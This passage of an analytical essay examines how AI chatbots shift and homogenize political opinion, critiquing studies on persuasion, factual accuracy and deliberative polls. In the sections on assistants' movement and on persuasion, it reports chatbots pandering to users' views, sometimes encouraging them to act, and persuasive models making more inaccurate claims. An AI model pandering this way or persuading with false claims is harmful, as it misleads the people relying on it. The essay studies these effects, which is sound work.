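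From Arse to Elbow questioned the scale, concluding after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, so that the far-left end was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the movement "away from the extremes" was away from the views of a recent president.

The blogger also asked why the simulated public kept its two peaks instead of forming a bell curve. The averaging is a likely reason. If a chatbot's position rises steadily with the user's, the formula narrows and shifts the distribution, but it can't merge the peaks or change anyone's place in the order from left to right. He took the surviving peaks as evidence that AI marginalizes unorthodox opinions more than it homogenizes the public, but a uniform narrowing does both, because it brings everyone closer together and leaves the ends of the scale empty.

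### How far people move

Experiments with real people can estimate how far an assistant moves users toward its own position, rather than assume it. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances*. About 2,500 people wrote about social issues while an AI assistant suggested text. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the researchers made the assistant lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's side, more than when people read similar suggestions as static text.

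Particle's news digest *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and that it occurred even when participants did not accept the suggested text. The pull is this shift divided by the distance between the average answer participants would otherwise have given and the answer the suggestions argued for. If that average was 3, the pull was 0.25 if the suggestions argued for 5, and 0.5 if they argued for 4. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wrote that participants "converged towards the platform's position", but an average shift doesn't establish that participants became more alike, since everyone could have moved half a point and stayed equally far apart.

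Most participants did not notice the bias. Warning them before they wrote, or telling them afterward, did not reduce the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Naaman calling this "the subtlest of manipulations". After an earlier experiment by the same group gave similar results, he said in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing with an assistant doesn't feel like persuasion because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

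Warnings may work in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI. In related research by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, people doing a simulated medical diagnosis could see the AI's mistakes for themselves, but a writer who gets a one-sided suggestion about the death penalty has no visible error to catch. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less well when people think it is politically biased, and notes that most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about whether it was. If the parties come to trust different assistants, an assistant will move each party's supporters by different amounts, and estimates from 2026 will not hold.

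An assistant can also shift opinions when nobody intends it to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Participants read either text from Wikipedia or one of three GPT-4o versions, with default, liberal or conservative framing. All versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

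| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This is the weakest of the three results, because the effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Karell calls the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment measured opinions after a single sitting, so it can't show whether the effects compound.

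The results by ideology are more useful for judging variety. Everyone in a group read the same summary, so *b* was 0. The readers furthest from the text did not move the most, although they should have if the pull were constant. The liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, so opinion as a whole shifted to the left while the gap between liberals and conservatives hardly changed. The conservative summaries clearly affected only conservatives, moving them 0.17 points to the right, and Shu and colleagues found strong statistical support for no effect on liberals. An assistant with the conservative framing would widen the camp gap. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that showing everyone the same text brings the camps closer together.

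Some researchers instead measure movement toward the assistant in what people write. In two experiments with simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that users who saw an AI summary of a discussion wrote better comments that were closer in meaning to the summary. This might be an early stage of homogenization, or it might mean only that both sides were now discussing the same points, since two people can use a summary's vocabulary to argue for opposite policies.

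### How far assistants move

Evidence on *b* comes from audits, in which researchers talk to an assistant as different kinds of user and compare its answers. In *AI Pandering* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, language models played people with various political views and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots adapted to it, recommending different news sources and expressing different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60 to 90 percent of conversations, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial viewpoint. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* describes similar personalized echo chambers in Brazilian politics.

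These percentages measure how often the chatbots moved toward their users' positions, not how far. A chatbot that moved a tenth of the way toward its user in nine out of ten conversations would have a *b* of about 0.09 and would narrow opinion almost as fast as one that never moved, so Burn-Murdoch's result and the audit's can both be true. But the audit found the most pandering to users with extreme views, so *b* probably varies across the scale, and the people whom a moderate assistant would pull furthest may get the least moderate answers.

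*AI Pandering* also reports that some conversations escalated until the assistant encouraged users to act in line with their views. This could be a sign of *b* above 1, where the assistant goes further than the user. But a person can become more determined without changing position, and a measure of distance would not detect that.

The knowledge that lets an assistant adapt to a user may also make it more persuasive. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated groups discussing 50 controversial statements over seven rounds, with language models playing all the people. In mixed groups, adding an AI adviser told to disagree changed the group's average rating by 0.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.21 if the adviser also had a profile of the person it was advising. These results may not hold for real people.

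Grisold and Schneider found that a neutral adviser changed the average rating of like-minded groups by 0.12, compared with 0.07 in mixed groups. They conclude that the adviser moderates like-minded groups, but they measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, so a group that moved away from the centre could have produced the same number.

### People and AI agents in one network

People also read text written by assistants alongside text written by other people. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, studied this on a grid of 25 positions, each starting with a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. At each step, a participant saw the statements from neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views.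 The new statement replaced the old one, and a different participant took the next turn. After eight rounds, the researchers compared a network of people, a network of Grok agents and an evenly mixed network.

They coded every statement as 1 (yes), 0 (neutral or mixed) or −1 (no) and used the variance as their polarization score. A typical starting grid, with 14 statements for and 11 against, has a variance of 0.99. The variance fell to 0.45 in the human network, an average of 0.36 in the Grok networks and 0.20 in the hybrid network, which therefore looks the least polarized.

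In the hybrid network, though, the negative statements disappeared. Only two kinds remained among the 25 statements, so a variance of 0.20 corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The score improved partly because one side of the question was gone. That might be a good outcome where evidence favours one side, but the variance would be the same if the affirmative statements had disappeared instead.

The difference between the networks may also be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and hybrid networks only once each. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and the interval they report for its average implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.25 between two runs. Changing the wording of the task changed the Grok networks' results more than replacing half of the agents with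 people did. The Grok networks ended at 0.57 when agents gave their own opinion and at 0.36 when they gave the group's likely view.

Gaubert and colleagues call the findings preliminary. In any case, the experiment can't measure movement toward the assistant's position, because each person took part once, was asked what others would accept, and never reported an opinion before and after.

### The swap test

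When the opinions of one assistant's users end up closer together, the users may have copied the assistant, or they may have responded to facts and reasons that any competent source would have given them. A swap test can help separate these explanations. The experimenter randomly assigns comparable people to assistants with different leanings and has them discuss the same question. The convergence is copying if each group moves toward its own assistant's position, and has some other cause if both groups move toward the same position.

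Suppose two groups start with the same answers as the eight people. The first group talks with an assistant whose position is 3, the second with one whose position is 7, and everyone moves halfway toward their assistant's position. The first group's average moves from 5 to 4 and the second's from 5 to 6. In each group, the camp gap falls from 6 to 3 and the variance from 11 to 2.75. An evaluator who saw only one group would report a large drop in polarization, but comparing the two shows that each group moved toward its own assistant's position.

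The test also gives a direct estimate of the pull:

λ = (difference between the groups' final averages) / (difference between the assistants' average positions)

In the example this is 2/4, or 0.5. The formula doesn't require measuring opinions before the conversation, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start and the drift toward the middle of the scale affects both groups equally.

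Copying may explain only part of a convergence. Suppose the two groups finish 1 point apart, giving a pull of 0.25, but the spread within each group has fallen by 40 percent. If each assistant told everyone in its group the same thing, a constant pull of 0.25 would reduce the spread by only 25 percent. Something common to both conversations, such as facts that both assistants reported, must explain the rest.

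*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Maurice Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues, 2023) comes close to a swap test. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured yes and others with one that favoured no. Each assistant shifted its users' opinions toward its own side. The *Science Advances* experiment used only one leaning per topic, so it compared a biased assistant with no assistant.

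Shu and colleagues also ran what amounts to a swap test by giving comparable readers liberal or conservative accounts of the same events. The two groups finished 0.31 points apart. If the texts stood at 4 and 2 on the opinion scale, the pull was 0.31/2, or about 0.16. The averages show that readers' opinions depended on which version they got. To tell whether each group became more uniform, the researchers would also have to compare the spread of opinions within the groups.

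The result proves that people's conclusions depended on which assistant selected the facts, so the evidence alone did not bring them together. But they didn't necessarily follow their assistant blindly. Both sets of summaries were accurate, and people who hear different selections of true facts can reasonably reach different conclusions.

An unequal result may reflect the assistants rather than the users. The conservative summaries might have failed to move liberals because liberals resisted them, or because GPT-4o writes less convincingly against its own leaning, a possibility Shu and colleagues raise. A pull measured on one topic also may not hold for another. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on biased information and sycophancy that uses ranked-choice voting, a policy many people know little about. People probably give way more easily on such a question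 than on abortion.

Random assignment also removes people's choice of assistant, which is an important part of ordinary use. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that chatbots may fracture along ideological lines. Suppose camp A chooses the assistant at 3 and camp B the one at 7, with a pull of 0.2. The gap between the camps falls only from 6 to 5.6, while the variance within each camp falls by 36 percent. Under random assignment, the gap would fall further, to 4.8, but the within-camp variance would fall by only 28 percent, because the two assistants would pull members of the same camp toward different positions. A swap test can supply the pull for this calculation, but the result also depends on who uses which assistant.

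The test is least informative when the assistants share a bias. If both stand at 3, their users will gather around 3, and the experimenter may mistake copying for independent agreement. This matters when comparing commercial products. In 2024 the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, reported that 23 of 24 AI platforms leaned left in almost all categories of policy question, according to UNN. Even if six different models moved people the same way, the cause could be good reasons or a shared bias.

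Experimenters can reduce the problem by instructing the assistants to take clearly different positions and checking that they do. But this can't remove assumptions that every version of a model shares, such as which options a debate includes. Comparing a model with a source outside AI can reveal some of these assumptions, as when Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's default summaries with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors have leanings too, so a difference between the two doesn't show which is biased.

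## Accuracy of beliefs about facts

A swap test compares assistants only with one another, so it can't show whether the conclusion their users reach is correct. On questions of fact, researchers can check that conclusion against the right answer. If two parties disagree about how many murders their country recorded last year, for example, researchers can look up the number. Convergence on that number is easier to defend than convergence on whatever view an assistant's answers favour.

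After talking with an assistant, two groups may have the same gap between camps and the same variance, even though one has converged around the true figure and the other around a false one. Comparing their beliefs with the true figure distinguishes these groups, which none of the earlier scores can do. Accuracy is evidence of informed convergence but doesn't prove it, since people can copy a correct number without understanding where it comes from.

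### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of statements a person correctly judges to be true or false. Suppose a quiz has ten true and ten false statements. Before a conversation, a woman accepts six of the true ones and four of the false ones, so she is right about 12 of the 20. Afterward she accepts eight of the true ones and six of the false ones. She is still right about 12 and has only become more credulous. If the quiz had contained only the true statements, her score would have risen from 60 to 80 percent.

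Researchers therefore distinguish between discernment, the ability to tell true statements from false ones, and a general readiness to answer "true". In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, participants judged statements by politicians, and partisanship mainly affected their readiness to answer "true". They were much more willing to believe statements that suited their politics (an effect size of about 0.66), but only slightly better at telling which of those statements were true (about 0.08).

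For numerical questions, the usual score is the squared error. Someone who guesses 50 when the truth is 30 is off by 20 and has a squared error of 400. Squaring makes large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

Neither score accounts for confidence, though being wrong and certain is worse than guessing wrong. Researchers can ask how likely a person thinks a statement is to be true and apply the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the statement is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A person who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Suppose a conversation changes none of a person's answers but raises their confidence in each from 60% to 90%. Their average score improves only if more than three quarters of the answers are right. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with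 language models, therefore measures changes in knowledge and changes in confidence separately.

Some studies only ask people whether they learned anything. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that helps voters choose between parties largely agreed that they understood politics better, with a median answer of 5 out of 7. The odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high among people who used chatbots daily as among those who rarely or never did. It would take a test of their knowledge to tell whether daily users learned more or just think well of chatbots.

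### The error of the average

A group's average can be accurate even when its members are not, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. The collective error is the distance between the group's average estimate and the true value. It is related to the errors of individuals by an identity that Scott Page, in *The Difference* (2007), calls the diversity prediction theorem:

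average individual squared error = squared collective error + variance

In symbols, if *n* people give estimates xᵢ with an average of x̄, and the truth is *t*, then

(1/*n*) Σ (xᵢ − t)² = (x̄ − t)² + (1/*n*) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The equation follows from squaring each person's error, which is their distance from the group's average plus the average's distance from the truth. This gives the two squares on the right and a cross term, which averages to zero because people's distances above and below the group's average cancel.

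Suppose five people estimate a quantity at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. They then talk with an assistant that estimates it at 40, and each moves their estimate halfway to 40, giving 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. The table shows the result for two possible true values.

| | Variance | Squared collective error | Average individual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is 30, before | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Truth is 30, after | 50 | 25 | 75 |
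| Truth is 50, before | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Truth is 50, after | 50 | 225 | 275 |

If the truth is 30, three of the five people end up closer to it, one is as far away as before, and the one who was exactly right is now 5 too high. But the group's average gets worse, moving from 30 to 35. This matters wherever people act on a group's combined judgment. If the five voted on whether the quantity is above 30, a majority would correctly answer no before the conversations and wrongly answer yes afterward.

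If the truth is 50, everything improves, even though the assistant is off by 10 in both cases. The group began 20 too low, so a source only 10 too low could help it. The answers and the fall in variance are the same in both cases, so whether the group's judgment improved depends only on the true value.

The identity also shows why improved individual accuracy can't rule out homogenization. If everyone in the first case had adopted the assistant's answer of 40, the average individual squared error would be 100, half its starting value, even though all five people would be making the same mistake. Whenever variance falls and the group's average stays the same, the average individual squared error falls by as much as the variance does. A researcher who reports that "people became more accurate" may therefore have found only convergence, so the results should report collective error separately.

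### When people see one another's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how these quantities change when people learn what others think. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Each student sat alone at a computer and estimated every answer five times, earning money for estimates within 40 percent of the truth. Between rounds, students received no information for two of the questions, the group's average from the previous round for two, and everyone's estimates for the other two.

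In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the variance of students' estimates but did not significantly reduce the collective error. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates. To measure this, the researchers counted how many estimates they could discard from each end of the sorted list while the rest still enclosed the true value. This count was about one lower in the groups that shared information. An outsider who consulted such a group would see close agreement around a number that might well be wrong. The students' confidence also grew more than it did when they received no information.

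The word "undermine" in the title refers to the effect on the group. The variance fell sharply and the collective error did not rise, so the identity implies that the average student ended closer to the truth.

These results depend on the type of average used. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For the number of murders registered in Switzerland, which was 198, the ordinary mean of the first guesses was 838, and the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very large values, was 174. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the guesses in all their calculations. But they showed the students the ordinary mean, because people know how to read it, and its inflated value drew low guesses upward, toward the truth. They suggest that this explains a slight decline in the collective error, so even this small gain may have come from the choice of which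 average to show.

*The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports a more encouraging result on more divisive questions. In two web experiments, which had 2,240 participants according to Inverse, Americans answered questions about matters such as how unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Each group consisted entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans, and participants could revise their answers after seeing the average answer of peers in their own party. Individual beliefs became 35 percent more accurate, according to the university press release *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019). Participants also moved closer to the other party, though they never saw its answers.

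The 35 percent figure is for individuals, and the identity predicts some individual gain from convergence alone. But Becker and colleagues argue that the wisdom of crowds survives partisan bias, which requires the groups' averages to remain accurate. This can happen if the people who know least revise their answers most. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves, for a mathematical model in which everyone's opinion carries similar weight, that influence improves a group's estimate if its more accurate members are harder to sway and worsens it if they are easier to sway.

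Becoming more accurate doesn't always bring parties together. If the truth is 30 and the parties average 20 and 45, the gap narrows as both move toward the truth. If they average 40 and 60, and only the first party learns the right answer, the gap widens from 20 to 30 although nobody has become less accurate. A researcher who repeats the partisan experiment should report the gap between the party averages as well as the distance between individual Democrats and Republicans, because the distance between individuals shrinks, on average, even when each party merely gathers around its old average.

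*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. Its reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on the initial estimates and how centralized the network is. In a centralized network, a few members influence many others. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, argues that such a group's accuracy depends only on that of its central members. In a decentralized network, where everyone has the same number of contacts, influence can improve the average estimate.

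A public that consults one assistant looks much more like a centralized network, so the benefit depends on how accurate the assistant's answer is compared with what the public would have believed on average without it.

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that information about others' choices helps a group if its members first make an independent judgment, and harms it if they don't. Experiments that ask for an answer before the conversation make people commit to a judgment first. Ordinary users often ask an assistant because they haven't formed one, so these experiments may make the assistant's effect on accuracy look better than it is in everyday use.

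### What people learn from chatbots

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, measured beliefs about facts and political opinions in the same trial. In their survey of 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election, 32 percent of chatbot users, or about 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote, so the trial's results could matter outside the laboratory.

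In the trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two randomly chosen topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine. At the end, everyone rated all the statements again. Each person's other two topics served as a comparison, to account for any change in ratings that came from answering twice.

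Research increased belief in the true statements relative to the false ones by about the same amount with either tool. The estimated gain was 0.26 in the statistical model's units, compared with an overall difference of 0.67 between belief in true and false statements. The additional effect of using a chatbot was 0.02 (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.13). Taylor and Richey found similar results in *AI chatbots and political learning*, using two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect.

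People in the British trial who researched a topic also came to agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The estimated shift was 0.23, and again the chatbots and the search engine hardly differed (0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16). The cause could be good evidence or a shared bias, as in a swap test where both groups move the same way. The websites may have leaned left, and the models may have too, since models learn largely from web text. Because the results are average shifts, they don't show whether participants' opinions became more alike.

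Luettgau and colleagues also tested for a change in "extremism", which they defined as an opinion crossing the centre of the scale, and found no difference between the tools. The measure doesn't fit its name, because they put the centre at 3.5, so a move from 3 to 4 would count but a move from 4 to 7 would not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes the ratings as running from 1 to 7, which would put the centre at 4.

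In a second trial with 1,711 participants, GPT-4o had instructions either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue persuasively for a side chosen at random. Neither version changed the average gain in accuracy compared with an ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). But users' beliefs could still have grown further apart. The supportive version would confirm correct beliefs in some users and false ones in others, and the version that argued for a random side would push some users toward the truth and others away from it. These effects could cancel in the average. Detecting them would require measuring the spread of the changes, or comparing users who started out right with users who started out wrong.

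Luettgau and colleagues note other limits. They studied four issues in one country, used short sessions, and left out models with a reputation for strong political bias. Newer chatbots search the web as they answer, so they differ less from search engines than the chatbots in these trials did.

### Persuasion and false claims

The assistants in the first British trial were answering questions, but assistants that aim to persuade can be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The study later appeared in *Science*, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Burn-Murdoch apparently relied on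 it for the 20 percent in his simulation.

The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. The most effective strategy, supplying facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions.

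They then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it was instructed to use other strategies.

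False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded no better. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could remove the false claims without losing much persuasive power.

The study measured the accuracy of the chatbots' claims and the change in users' opinions, but not what users came to believe about the facts. The most persuasive conditions averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims overall, 16 percent of them inaccurate. A user in the most persuasive conditions heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, rather than the overall average of about 5 and 1. She might end up with more true beliefs and more false ones. A quiz that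 mixed claims from her conversation with comparable claims she had not heard would measure both effects.

An assistant that depolarizes its users is also persuading them. A developer who trained a model to shrink the gap between camps as much as possible would be selecting for persuasiveness, and might unintentionally make the model less accurate. Walter reduced this risk by giving his bot fact-checked arguments.

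### Knowing what opponents think

People also hold factual beliefs about one another's views. A perception gap is the difference between what people think the other camp believes and what its members believe. In *The Perception Gap* (2019), the organisation More in Common reported that American Democrats and Republicans thought almost twice as many of their opponents held extreme views as did.

To measure the gap, a researcher asks members of each camp to estimate the other's answers and compares the estimates with survey results. In the earlier example of eight people on a scale from 0 to 10, the camps average 2 and 8. If camp A thinks camp B averages 9.5, its error is 1.5. If an assistant then reports the real survey figure and camp A believes it, the error falls to 0, and camp A thinks its opponents are 6 points away instead of 7.5. Measures of policy positions would not detect this improvement,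 because nobody's position has changed and the camps are still 6 points apart.

Asking people to rate their own understanding of their opponents, as Walter did, can't replace a test of accuracy. People can feel that they understand the other side better after talking to an invented member of it, such as one of Kim and colleagues' chatbots.

The correct answer can also change during the study. In outcome 1, camp B's average falls from 8 to 7, so a member of camp A who correctly answered 8 beforehand would be wrong by 1 if she gave the same answer afterward. Researchers therefore have to compare each estimate with the opinions people held when it was made.

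A loss of variety can make a stereotype correct. Suppose camp A believes that everyone in camp B answers 8. At first this is wrong, because camp B's answers range from 6 to 10. In outcome 3, everyone in camp B does answer 8, so camp A's belief becomes correct even though its members have learned nothing. A smaller perception gap is therefore good news only if the estimates have changed, rather than the opinions they describe. Researchers can tell which happened by asking participants how many opponents hold each position, not just their average position.

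### Where the answer key fails

Facts settle few political disputes entirely. The number of immigrants who arrived last year is a factual matter, even if the official figure may be an estimate with a margin of error, but whether it should be lower depends on what people value. In seven survey experiments reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin found that telling Americans the true size of the immigrant population corrected their exaggerated estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. An assistant with the same result would make its users better informed without depolarizing them, and a camp gap would show no effect.

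The result is harder to judge when opinions on a question of value converge but beliefs about the relevant facts do not become more accurate. New facts can't have caused the convergence, but people might have weighed a moral argument they had not considered before, and a quiz can't measure that.

The choice of questions can also favour one side. Suppose supporters of parties A and B each accept 80 percent of the statements that suit their own party and 50 percent of those that suit the other party, regardless of whether they are true. A quiz contains ten true statements, eight of which suit party A and two of which suit party B. Party A's supporters get 7.4 right on average, and party B's supporters get 5.6. If an assistant then makes party B's supporters as receptive to party A's statements as to their own, their average score rises to 8. The researcher would report that they had learned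 facts, when they had only become more willing to accept party A's statements, true or false.

With equal numbers of true and false statements on each side, both parties would score 50 percent before and after, which correctly shows that neither can tell true from false. Luettgau and colleagues balanced their material politically. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a similar precaution for opinions, in which six economic topics were chosen so that they would not all suit the same party. But if the evidence on some issue mostly supports one party, a balanced quiz hides how much more often the other party is wrong about it.

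Survey respondents sometimes give wrong answers that they don't believe. They may say that the economy did badly under a president they dislike because they want to criticize him, which researchers call partisan cheering. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by offering small payments for correct answers and for answering "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so many respondents had either known the correct answer or been aware that they didn't know it.

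*Do you really believe that?*, a later study, found that about 15 percent of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30 percent of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. No such extreme groups appeared when participants were paid to give numerical estimates. But some of the difference may come from asking people to estimate a number instead of rating a statement.

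Paying people for correct answers doesn't always reduce partisan bias in their answers. The experiment in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* used 20 short messages about research findings that most people would not have known, half of them altered to be false. Some of the 350 participants could earn ten cents for each message they classified correctly, but partisan beliefs persisted. This fits with the earlier results if people knowingly give false partisan answers mainly about facts they already know. When a claim is unfamiliar, they don't know the correct answer and may sincerely believe what suits their side.

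Partisans sometimes give the answer that favors their side even when they know it is wrong, and this cheering can make an assistant look like a better teacher than it is. After a civil conversation, a partisan may feel less need to score a point and give the answer he knew all along. His answer is then counted as a corrected false belief, and the camps' answers move closer, though only his mood has changed. Paying both the control group and the conversation group for accurate answers, before and after, would remove much of this effect. Becker has pointed out that the participants in his partisan experiments were motivated to be accurate, as were Lorenz's students, whereas people who ask an assistant about politics at home usually lose nothing by being wrong.

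## Deliberation as a standard for healthy opinion change

Whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month depends partly on what people value, so researchers can't check opinions about it against a correct answer. They can still compare how opinions change among an assistant's users with how they change among people in a balanced, informed discussion. If the changes are similar, that is some evidence that the users are responding to reasons, whichever direction their opinions move.

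### How a deliberative poll works

The best-documented discussions of this kind are deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of the public about a set of policy proposals. They give the participants briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, and assign them at random to small groups. Moderators keep the discussion fair without steering it toward any option or toward agreement. The groups also question a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone answers the original survey again. Their new answers are used to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the proposals properly.

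Early polls brought all participants together for a weekend. In online versions, software can moderate by queuing speakers and limiting each turn to 45 seconds.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses four deliberative polls as a standard for AI. It covers 65 proposals that Americans deliberated about between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine, on taxes, benefits, energy and voting, came from the America in One Room polls. The other 36, on how AI chatbots should behave, came from a forum that Stanford researchers ran with Meta.

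They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The models' only special instruction for the political conversations was to keep their names secret, so these conversations were closer to ordinary use than those in Walter's trials, where the bot had a target.

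For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a model. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). People who talked with a model about travel didn't show this pattern, so answering the questions twice or using a chatbot isn't enough to explain it.

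Matching average shifts can't show whether people kept their variety of opinion. On the spread of opinion, the AI conversations and the polls differed.

After the AI conversations, the standard deviation of opinions on the 0 to 10 scale rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and by 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. In the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The rise was significant compared with the same people's earlier answers (*p* < 0.01), but not compared with the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The travel group had only about 85 people per topic, so that comparison is imprecise. It gives weak evidence that the conversations increased the spread of opinion and no evidence that they reduced it.

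The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls (*p* = 0.02) but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, *p* = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues preregistered the analysis of the standard deviation as exploratory, but they did not preregister this analysis of the party gap.

These results count against Burn-Murdoch's simulation, which assumed that every user moves 20 percent of the way toward the chatbot's position. If that were true and the chatbots' positions varied less than their users', the spread of opinion should have shrunk.

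Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than people with opposing views would be, but they did not test this. Agreement alone could explain why opinions failed to converge, but it would not explain a wider spread, which in the pull model requires an assistant to argue for a position more extreme than its user's. Another possibility is that people who began near the middle without much of an opinion formed one during the conversation.

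The six models influenced opinion in similar ways, although users rated them quite differently. GPT-5, for example, was rated lower than the others on most questions about how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversation was. Only one of the 12 topics showed a significant difference between models, and that difference was not significant after correcting for the 12 tests. But each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. If the models do have the same influence, people won't offset one assistant's effect on public opinion by switching to another.

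### Who changes places with whom

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also look at whether people change places with one another, which it calls opinion mixing. Suppose four people start at 1, 3, 7 and 9 and end with the answers 3, 4, 6 and 7. They could get there in two ways.

| | Before | After shrinking | After reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
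| Person A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Person B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Person C | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Person D | 9 | 7 | 7 |

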